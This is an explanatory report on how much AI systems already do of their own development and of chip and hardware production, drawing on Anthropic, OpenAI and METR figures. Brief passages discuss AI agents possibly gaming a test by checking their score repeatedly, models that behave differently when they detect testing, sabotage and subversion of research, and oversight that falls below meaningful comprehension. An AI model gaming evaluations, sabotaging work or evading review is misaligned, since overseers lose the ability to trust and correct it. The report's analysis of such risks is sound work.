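In the examples of unlimited software and unlimited mental work, the freed workers stay idle. If the office workers in the second example moved to manual jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. But Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future do let workers move, so Binder's reply weakens their examples more than their forecasts. More importantly, Jones and Tonetti assume that a fifth of output goes into new machines and buildings, whereas Binder expects owners to reinvest most of it.

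Binder was writing about physical production, where an accountant could plausibly learn to pack boxes. Moving people into choosing a research direction is harder. A programmer whose job AI has taken may have little idea which experiments are worth running, and a committee of 20 doesn't reach a decision 20 times as fast as one person. Twenty people could direct 20 separate projects, which would help if the projects didn't depend on one another.

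The same difficulty might apply to machines. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that each original idea depends on the last, so running more copies of an AI researcher would not produce them any sooner. Faster thinking would help, since a system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in less than four days. Research directed by people would therefore be more constrained than research directed by AI, because nobody knows how to speed up human thinking that much.

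There is some evidence on how tight the constraint is now. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If staff used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, then making coding instant would give them twice as much time for everything else. They could then do twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code.

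An eightfold rise is far more than that model allows. Even if half the new code were padding, the rise would still be fourfold. Kwa concludes that extra code must partly make up for a shortage of other work, and estimates that each researcher gets roughly 2.5 times as much done. The main doubt is whether the extra code is useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now generate many tools they would never have written by hand. If Anthropic's staff do the same on a large scale, code output is a poor measure of how much research they get done.

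### Four models of automated AI research

People who work on AI disagree about whether such constraints will last. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past one another because they had different models in mind. The last column of the table lists the evidence to expect if each model is right.

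| Model | What happens | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does ever more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next | AI takes over one kind of human task after another, and the pace of progress rises each time |
| Fizzle | AI does ever more of the research, but each improvement yields less | People do less and less of the work, yet capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some activities and never takes over others | The same few human tasks take up a growing share of each project |
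| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Researchers' jobs keep changing, and people remain central even if progress is fast |

In the explosion model, AI might at first make research 20 percent more productive than people working alone, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but faster progress soon lets AI do them too. The fizzle model starts the same way, so a rising share of work done by AI fits both. To tell them apart, we would need to measure what each round of research achieved, for example by tracking how much computing it takes to train a model to a fixed standard.

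For Amdahl's law, the report's examples of tasks that might stay human are devising whole new research programmes and running data centres. In the expanding pie, the human tasks are new ones, like much of the work people have moved into since 1800. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out because its list of tasks is fixed and only the ways of doing them change. To detect an expanding pie, Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new tasks that AI can't yet do. They also suggest tracking hiring. A company that laid off junior engineers while recruiting scientists would presumably expect AI to take over engineering first.

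Participants nevertheless doubted that evidence would settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When the workshop met, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, those expecting fast progress see a process that will speed itself up. Those expecting slow progress reply that the tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only reaching its limit sooner.

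Amdahl's law gives another reason for doubt. When machines are twice as fast as people, a company where humans do 10 percent of the work moves 1.8 times as fast as before, and one where they do 1 percent moves 2.0 times as fast. Few companies could measure their progress well enough to notice the difference, yet however fast the machines become, the first company's speedup is limited to 10 times and the second's to 100 times. The most telling evidence would come from the hardest work, such as setting the direction of a research programme, but Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little such evidence until shortly before full automation.

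### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic describes one future in which people still choose research directions and judge results, and another in which AI builds its own successors. In the first, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the second, the pace of development depends largely on the supply of computing power, and people mostly oversee and check the AI's work. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading for the first.

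The figures for the first future are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. Amdahl's law limits the gain to about 11-fold if that share is 9 percent, and to 100-fold if it is 1 percent. For a company of 100 to do the work of 100,000, a 1,000-fold gain, the human share could be at most 0.1 percent. People would have to choose directions much faster or hand most of those choices to AI, and handing them over leads towards the other future.

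Human code review has already become one such bottleneck at Anthropic. Staff also have far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue, so choosing among them has become harder.

Anthropic has partly dealt with the review problem by having an AI reviewer read proposed changes before they enter the codebase. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, including mistakes that engineers had missed. This improves checking, but it also shows that a human bottleneck can disappear without people getting any faster, because the company can give the judging to a machine as well.

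The number of people still involved is a poor measure of how self-sufficient such a system is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a loop in which better AI makes research more productive, after some delay and with some losses. The loop can be almost closed with many people still in it, provided they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. By the same reasoning, three slow reviewers could cause more delay than 300 quick ones.

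### Will AI take over research judgement too?

If research judgement is only a skill, people may not stay a bottleneck for long. Anthropic gives two reasons for expecting AI to acquire it or to manage largely without it. First, most progress in AI needs little inspiration. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and between them researchers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. Second, "research taste" may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems did badly at first but later learned to do well. Anthropic's models have also been getting better at choosing the next step in a research session.

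The first reason shows that AI could do a great deal without good judgement, but the rare ideas may still matter because the routine work in between may depend on them. The second is an analogy, and Anthropic admits that today's training methods may not be enough. One difference is that code can be tested within seconds, whereas it may take a year to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing, so there are far fewer results to learn from. But human researchers also learn from only a handful of projects, and some still develop excellent judgement.

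Even perfect research judgement would not determine what purpose an AI system should serve. A machine may become more skilled than any engineer at predicting which experiment will make a robot arm cheaper, but whether a company ought to make its arms cheaper or safer depends on what people want. If AI takes over research judgement, people will no longer be needed to keep progress fast, but they might still have good reasons to keep choosing the goals.

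### Direction that slows and direction that steers

How much people slow a system down is a poor measure of how much they steer it. If an engineer takes a week to sign drawings without understanding them, every new robot arm arrives a week late but is otherwise the same. The managers might spend only one afternoon deciding that no arm may ever press on a person hard enough to injure them, and that decision would affect every later design.

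A company can measure the delay fairly easily by recording how long its machines wait for people. To find out whether those people are steering, it has to ask both whether a different decision would have led to a different successor and whether they understood enough to choose the one they wanted. Someone who rejected a tenth of the proposals at random would slow the work and change the result, but wouldn't be steering it.

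*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses a threshold of understanding below which oversight becomes meaningless. Understanding can fall that low when hundreds or thousands of AI agents produce more code than people can review, and staff step in only when something looks wrong. Faster research makes this worse, even if reviewers are as careful as before. At 20 times the speed, a monthly review has to cover what used to be 20 months of work.

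Competition will probably make companies less patient with human decisions, and under Amdahl's law that pressure should grow as machines get faster. When machines are twice as fast as people, cutting the human share of the work from 5 percent to 1 percent speeds up the whole project by about 4 percent. When they are 100 times as fast, the same cut triples the project's speed. A company that can't tell which human decisions are steering the system may well remove those along with the ones that only cause delay.

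People are more likely to keep using ways of steering that take little time. They can set limits in advance, as the managers did for the robot arm, or check a sample of the work closely instead of glancing at all of it. Suppose that AI agents make 1,000 changes a day, ten of them harmful, and that reviewers have time to study 50 properly. If they pick those 50 at random and recognise any harmful change they study, they have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 92 percent chance within five days. The agents don't have to wait for the reviews, so the reviewers will find most problems after the changes are already in use. That is tolerable when the company can undo the changes, but much less so when the flawed system has already started training its successor.

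## How much of their own development do AI systems now do?

AI systems now carry out much of the work of developing new AI models. They also do some of the design, at least when people have set the problem and the scoring, but people still choose nearly all the goals. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own systems and decide what to publish. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026.

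### Execution

As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90 percent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure probably understates Claude's share slightly, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and ordinary software generates some of the remaining code automatically.

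The share of code an AI writes doesn't measure how much of the design it did. Suppose an engineer works out a new training method, writes the 500 lines that implement it, and asks Claude for another 4,500 lines to load the data, save the results and draw the charts. Claude has written 90 percent of the code but designed almost none of the method. At the other extreme, an engineer can describe a fault and leave Claude to find the cause. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. People would normally have needed two or three days.

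Anthropic tracks how often Claude Code finishes a job without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the rate was 76 percent in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. But a Claude model judges the results, and the mix of problems staff give Claude Code changes from month to month.

Some of the development work that AI does would not have happened without it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably would not have paid an engineer to spend four years on it, so it would be wrong to count the project as four years of labour saved.

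A fixed test avoids the problem of changing workloads. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model the same code for training a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

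Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't predict how much faster real training could become. A person with a month to spend might also get well past the researcher's 4. The comparison between models is more reliable, and it shows a large rise, from 3 to 52 in under a year. Because people set the goal and the checks in advance, the test mostly measures execution, though finding a faster way to do a calculation involves some design.

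### Design

The best evidence on design is Anthropic's April 2026 project on weaker models supervising stronger ones, in which Claude agents devised every experiment. Anthropic scored them on a scale with a known bottom and top. The bottom was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the top was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The share of the gap that a method recovers is then

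(score − bottom) / (top − bottom)

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap between the bottom and top scores in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97 percent. If the bottom score were 60 points and the top 80, for illustration, the humans would have scored 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours, so some of their advantage may have come from making more attempts rather than from having better ideas. That distinction matters for judging whether AI is already a better designer than a person with the same time, but it may not matter much to a company, because the hourly computing cost is far less than it pays a researcher.

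The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible reason is that the agents could check their score repeatedly, and so found methods that suited the particular test. The test also had a known maximum score, which let the agents tell how close they were to finishing. Most research has no known maximum, so someone trying to invent a better training method does not know how good the best one would be.

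The project is still good evidence that AI can design research, since nobody told the agents which methods to try. It is much weaker evidence that AI could design its own successor, because that would take many such projects, and somebody would have to decide which to run and which results to combine.

### Direction

Anthropic has tested whether its models can choose the next step in an investigation better than its researchers do. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour, showed various models only the work before that moment, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

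Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. With only 129 moments, sampling error alone could move each figure by about 8 percentage points either way. More importantly, Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

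We can use both results to ask when it would make sense to replace the researcher's judgement entirely. If q is the share of moments at which the researcher is about to take a detour, the model has the better suggestion in

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all cases. This is more than half only if q is above about 68 percent, and researchers who went wrong that often would presumably not keep their jobs. If they went wrong a fifth of the time, the model would have the better idea in about 29 percent of cases. It would be a useful second opinion, provided that the researcher could tell when to take its advice.

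Choosing the next step also directs the research only in a small way. When a researcher has asked why a training run keeps crashing, deciding what to check first is part of answering that question. There is some evidence on larger choices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The experiment tested research judgement, but people had already decided that benchmark scores were what mattered.

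In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI sorted the text that its researchers' coding agents produced into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. A more convincing reason to think that AI does little of the directing at OpenAI is that, according to the company, its people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

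### Research tasks without human help

OpenAI announced in the same September report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. A day of an agent's time isn't necessarily equivalent to a day of a person's, though, and over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

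OpenAI gave newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

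Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Both are mostly execution, so we can't assume that AI will take over all execution before it starts on design. The 25 percent and Anthropic's 80 percent come from different companies, but they would be compatible even within one company, because a model can write nearly every line of a program and still need an engineer to step in halfway through.

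These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. The success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability if researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, and faster if they learn which tasks suit agents. The number of hours is an estimate of how long a person would take. In its September analysis, OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, that method would give a success rate of 50 percent, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

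Success on single tasks is also weak evidence that an agent can complete a whole project. OpenAI points out that a failure at any stage of research can hold up the rest. If a project needed five tasks in a row and an agent had a 46 percent chance of completing each one without help, it would complete the project about 2 percent of the time. At 79 percent per task, it would do so 31 percent of the time. People who step in at the right moment can therefore greatly improve the chance of finishing, even if they do only a small part of the work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

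OpenAI's results are also much lower than benchmarks would suggest. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. According to Anthropic, METR found that Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours with a 50 percent success rate. Several months later, agents at OpenAI still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from the gap between benchmark results and AI companies' own work that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those in Google's, even when the models match. Naam attributes this gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

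That is probably much of the explanation, but Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as given, no AI could complete more than 80 percent of them. The comparison at 50 percent is less vulnerable to this objection, and it still leaves a gap of at least four to eight times. METR has been trying to make its tests more realistic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

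### Staff surveys

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without AI, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic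 at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

METR has criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to help show that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating what the survey asked about. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

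AI's contribution is hard to measure partly because working faster isn't the same as producing more value. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart-drawing tool in one hour instead of ten. If the tool was barely worth an hour's work, the researcher has gained almost nothing. Speed estimates can also understate the gain, because they may miss ways AI helps with more valuable tasks.

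Randomised trials can compare the same kind of task with and without AI, but developers now dislike working without AI so much that they distort the trials. METR (2026) found in February that some developers had stopped submitting the tasks on which AI would help them most, in case the trial made them do those tasks without it. One developer avoided work that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

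Suppose the same developer also had a task that took three hours without AI and 2.5 with it. On both tasks together, AI makes the developer about five times faster (23 hours without it, 4.5 with it). If the developer submits only the smaller task, the trial will record a speed-up of 1.2. Trials can therefore underestimate AI's help because people choose what to work on, and surveys can exaggerate it for much the same reason.

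### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster, rather than how much faster its staff worked. The investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It relies on donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

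METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included unreleased Anthropic models, which METR dated by when most employees could use them. METR saw these models' scores but didn't try the models itself.

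Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. A slow period before October 2025 could also make the later speedup look larger than it was. If Anthropic's normal rate was 10 points a year but it gained only 8 a year in the earlier period, a later rate of 16 would look like a doubling, though it would be only 60 percent above normal.

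It is also hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Some of it may come from hiring, which one researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. METR calls this estimate subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

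Better training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. A change after October 2025 is hard to attribute to reasoning models, because companies had been developing them for more than a year by then, but a similar advance in training could have contributed.

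Taken literally, METR's central figures imply that Anthropic without AI would progress at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice that pace. By the removal test, losing its AI would therefore slow its progress by about 40 percent. METR gives no comparable figure for removing the people. Brinsa reports that METR mostly found people doing research with AI's help, although employees had begun to see AI work more independently on parts of the training process. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas.

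The estimates so far range from 1.6 to 12, but they measure different things.

| Source | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Speed of research engineering, before Mythos Preview was announced | 1.6× |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Research done per person, inferred from code output | More than 2× |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | Employees' estimates of their own output | 4× |
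| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026, reported by Brinsa | Employees' estimates of their own speed with the best internal model | 12× |
| METR, October 2026 | Rate at which Anthropic's models improve, from all causes | About 2× |

The last two rows could both be roughly right. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may have to wait for chips, and ten quick experiments may all fail. In the idea equation, if λ is 0.5, four times as much research effort produces only twice as much progress, and twelve times as much produces about 3.5 times as much. Still, the Slack polls were informal emoji votes, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Kwa's figure is a personal estimate that others at METR disagree with.

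Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to imply that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. It is probably fairest to conclude that well-informed outsiders found a large acceleration likely, but that people who can't see the redacted evidence can't check how likely it is.

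The redactions matter most for predicting further acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent it over the following year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. It is far from certain that the acceleration will compound, because a single doubling of the pace is consistent with either a process that keeps accelerating or a one-time gain from giving researchers much better tools.

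### The companies' thresholds

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name levels of ability at which they will take stronger precautions. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra explains, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

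In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

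In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 filing on 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. So the announcement did not mean Anthropic had established that AI was already doubling the pace, let alone that Claude had started to design its own successors.

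Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement is fairly narrow, because expected progress counts as well as observed progress. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well above and below it, so the public evidence doesn't show whether current models alone are enough. The threshold doesn't require AI by itself to double the pace. On METR's central figures, AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7.

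When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it judged that neither model reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. In that year's version of the framework, a model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. A higher level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for acceleration and another for autonomy.

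| Company and level | Version | What would meet it | Could people still design the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | July 2026 | Progress at 2× the fastest earlier rate, observed or expected, plausibly because of AI | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | April 2025 | As much help as a mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | April 2025 | A superhuman research scientist, or progress at 5× the 2024 rate for several months | Possibly, if the company meets it by speed |
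| Google DeepMind, acceleration | February 2025 | Substantially faster progress, such as 2× the 2020–2024 rate | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, autonomy | February 2025 | AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Not for that team's work |

These companies revise their frameworks, so older versions show how the approaches differ but may not show what each company would do today. The main difference is whether they measure the pace of progress or what AI can do alone. A company could double its pace while people devised every experiment and AI only wrote the code, or it could automate a whole research team and gain little speed because it was short of chips. A threshold for pace is more useful if the worry is that safety research won't keep up, while one for autonomy is better if the worry is that nobody will understand how the next model was made.

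### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements to fill the gaps in this evidence. Some would show how much of the research AI does, and others whether people can still oversee it.

| Type | Measurement | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Tests of AI research skills | How well AI replicates papers, runs experiments and chooses ideas |
| Experiment | Comparisons with people | Results from AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks |
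| Experiment | Oversight drills | The share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's safeguards catch |
| Experiment | Misalignment tests | How far AI tends to deceive, sabotage or game its score |
| Experiment | Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in computing needed to reach a fixed standard |
| Survey | Staff views | How staff use AI and how much they think it helps, by type of task |
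| Survey | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research priorities, training runs and releases |
| Operations | Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software |
| Operations | Checks of past work | The share of AI's work with defects, by how closely people had reviewed it |
| Operations | Subversion incidents | Real cases of AI trying to undermine research or hide misbehaviour |
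| Organisation | Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| Organisation | Use of computing | How a company divides its computing among research activities |
| Organisation | Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending |
| Organisation | Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval |

The survey of high-stakes decisions would be especially useful because it would cover direction, the area with the least existing evidence. A company might find that AI had drafted the options for nine of its last ten training runs, and that managers had picked the first option every time. The share of merged code and the success rate on short tasks would not show this.

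No single measurement shows how much of their own development AI systems do. If a company spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on researchers, its capital share is 80 percent. That share will rise if AI replaces researchers, but also if chips become more expensive. If headcount fell at the same time, automation would be a more likely explanation. Tests of research skills are also limited, because most cover software engineering and models soon score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so misalignment tests may make them look safer than they are.

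Chan and colleagues also discuss what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight, in their sense, requires people to understand the research and use that understanding to control it. If agents make 6,000 changes a week and each needs ten minutes of review, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours. If staff spend 400 hours on review, the gap is 600 hours. Automation could widen the gap by producing more changes or by leaving fewer people who know the code well. It could also narrow the gap if AI made fewer mistakes than people or freed people to review changes by taking over routine work.

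Companies could start with the easier measurements. OpenAI's November report already covers where researchers spend their time, what they think of AI and how the company's use of agents compares with its labour costs. Checking past work would take the most effort, because a company has to record which work AI did and how closely anyone reviewed it, then wait for defects to appear. Some of the results would be commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can already estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, but those sources don't show whether a person or an AI chose the most recent experiment.

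## How much of their physical production can machines do?

An AI system that designs its successor still needs chips to train it on, electricity to run the chips and a building to put them in. In a January 2026 post, Cotra traces this supply chain back to the mines that produce very pure quartz. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Someone also has to build data centres and power stations, and if robots do all this work, other factories have to make and repair the robots.

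Machines already do much of the lifting, cutting and fastening, particularly inside factories. People still organise the work, step in when the machines can't handle a task, and lead most of the design. AI has visibly contributed to chip design, which engineers already do mostly on computers.

### Mining, materials and power

Machines do less well when the work varies or is spread over a large area. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave three examples in a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*: working in a mine in Chile, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Lee thinks robots could do 99 percent of many such jobs, but that a person would have to be nearby for the rest.

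That remaining 1 percent can take more people than it seems. Suppose a mine employs 100 people for 40 hours a week each, and machines take over 99 percent of the hours. The other 40 hours would fill one job. But if a machine can jam at any time and has to be fixed right away, someone has to be there all 168 hours of the week, which takes more than four full-time workers. People could cover several mines by controlling robots remotely, but the mines would still depend on people.

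Some of the work on materials and parts is also still manual. Policy Gradients gives the example of cleaning excess metal off castings, which is hot, noisy and dangerous. Each casting comes out slightly different, so a robot with fixed movements can't clean them properly. People also assemble nearly all the wiring in cars by hand, because wires bend unpredictably, although simple AI systems have begun to help robots with some of this work. Robots contain castings and wiring too, so a robot factory that made all its own parts would face the same problems.

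Cotra points out that people might keep building and maintaining power stations even after AI could do it with robots. How much of the work machines do therefore depends on whether anyone has installed the AI, as well as on what it can do. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain, recording what people and machines do at each step. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but that number is hard to check without such a map.

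### Chip design

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip it developed with the American company Broadcom. Jalapeño is for inference, or running finished models for users. OpenAI says that it took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process".

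OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI explored different ways of implementing the design, shortened the cycle of changing and checking it, and helped improve the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power would fit on the chip. If we go by who supplied the method, AI probably designed some of those circuits, at least in part. But OpenAI doesn't say which ideas came from AI and which from engineers, and Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* criticises the two companies for disclosing so little.

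We also can't credit AI alone for the nine-month schedule. OpenAI gives two other reasons for it, Broadcom's expertise and close work between the hardware and software teams. The nine months may leave out earlier work, since *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024, about two years before the unveiling.

The evidence is better for programming the chip, because OpenAI compared AI's work with its own experts' work. For selected parts of one model, programs written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the experts' versions. The whole model would speed up less. If those parts took up 40 percent of its running time, making them 1.8 times faster would make the model about 1.2 times faster. AI also helped the team get three models outside the original plan running well on the chip within two months.

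OpenAI's Jalapeño chip comes fairly close to a machine helping to build its successor's hardware. OpenAI's models helped design the chip, which will run later models, and the company is already developing a second generation. But Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed for training, and OpenAI says it will keep using chips from Nvidia and others. Jalapeño could still help with research indirectly, because the agents that write code and run experiments are already trained and need chips for inference.

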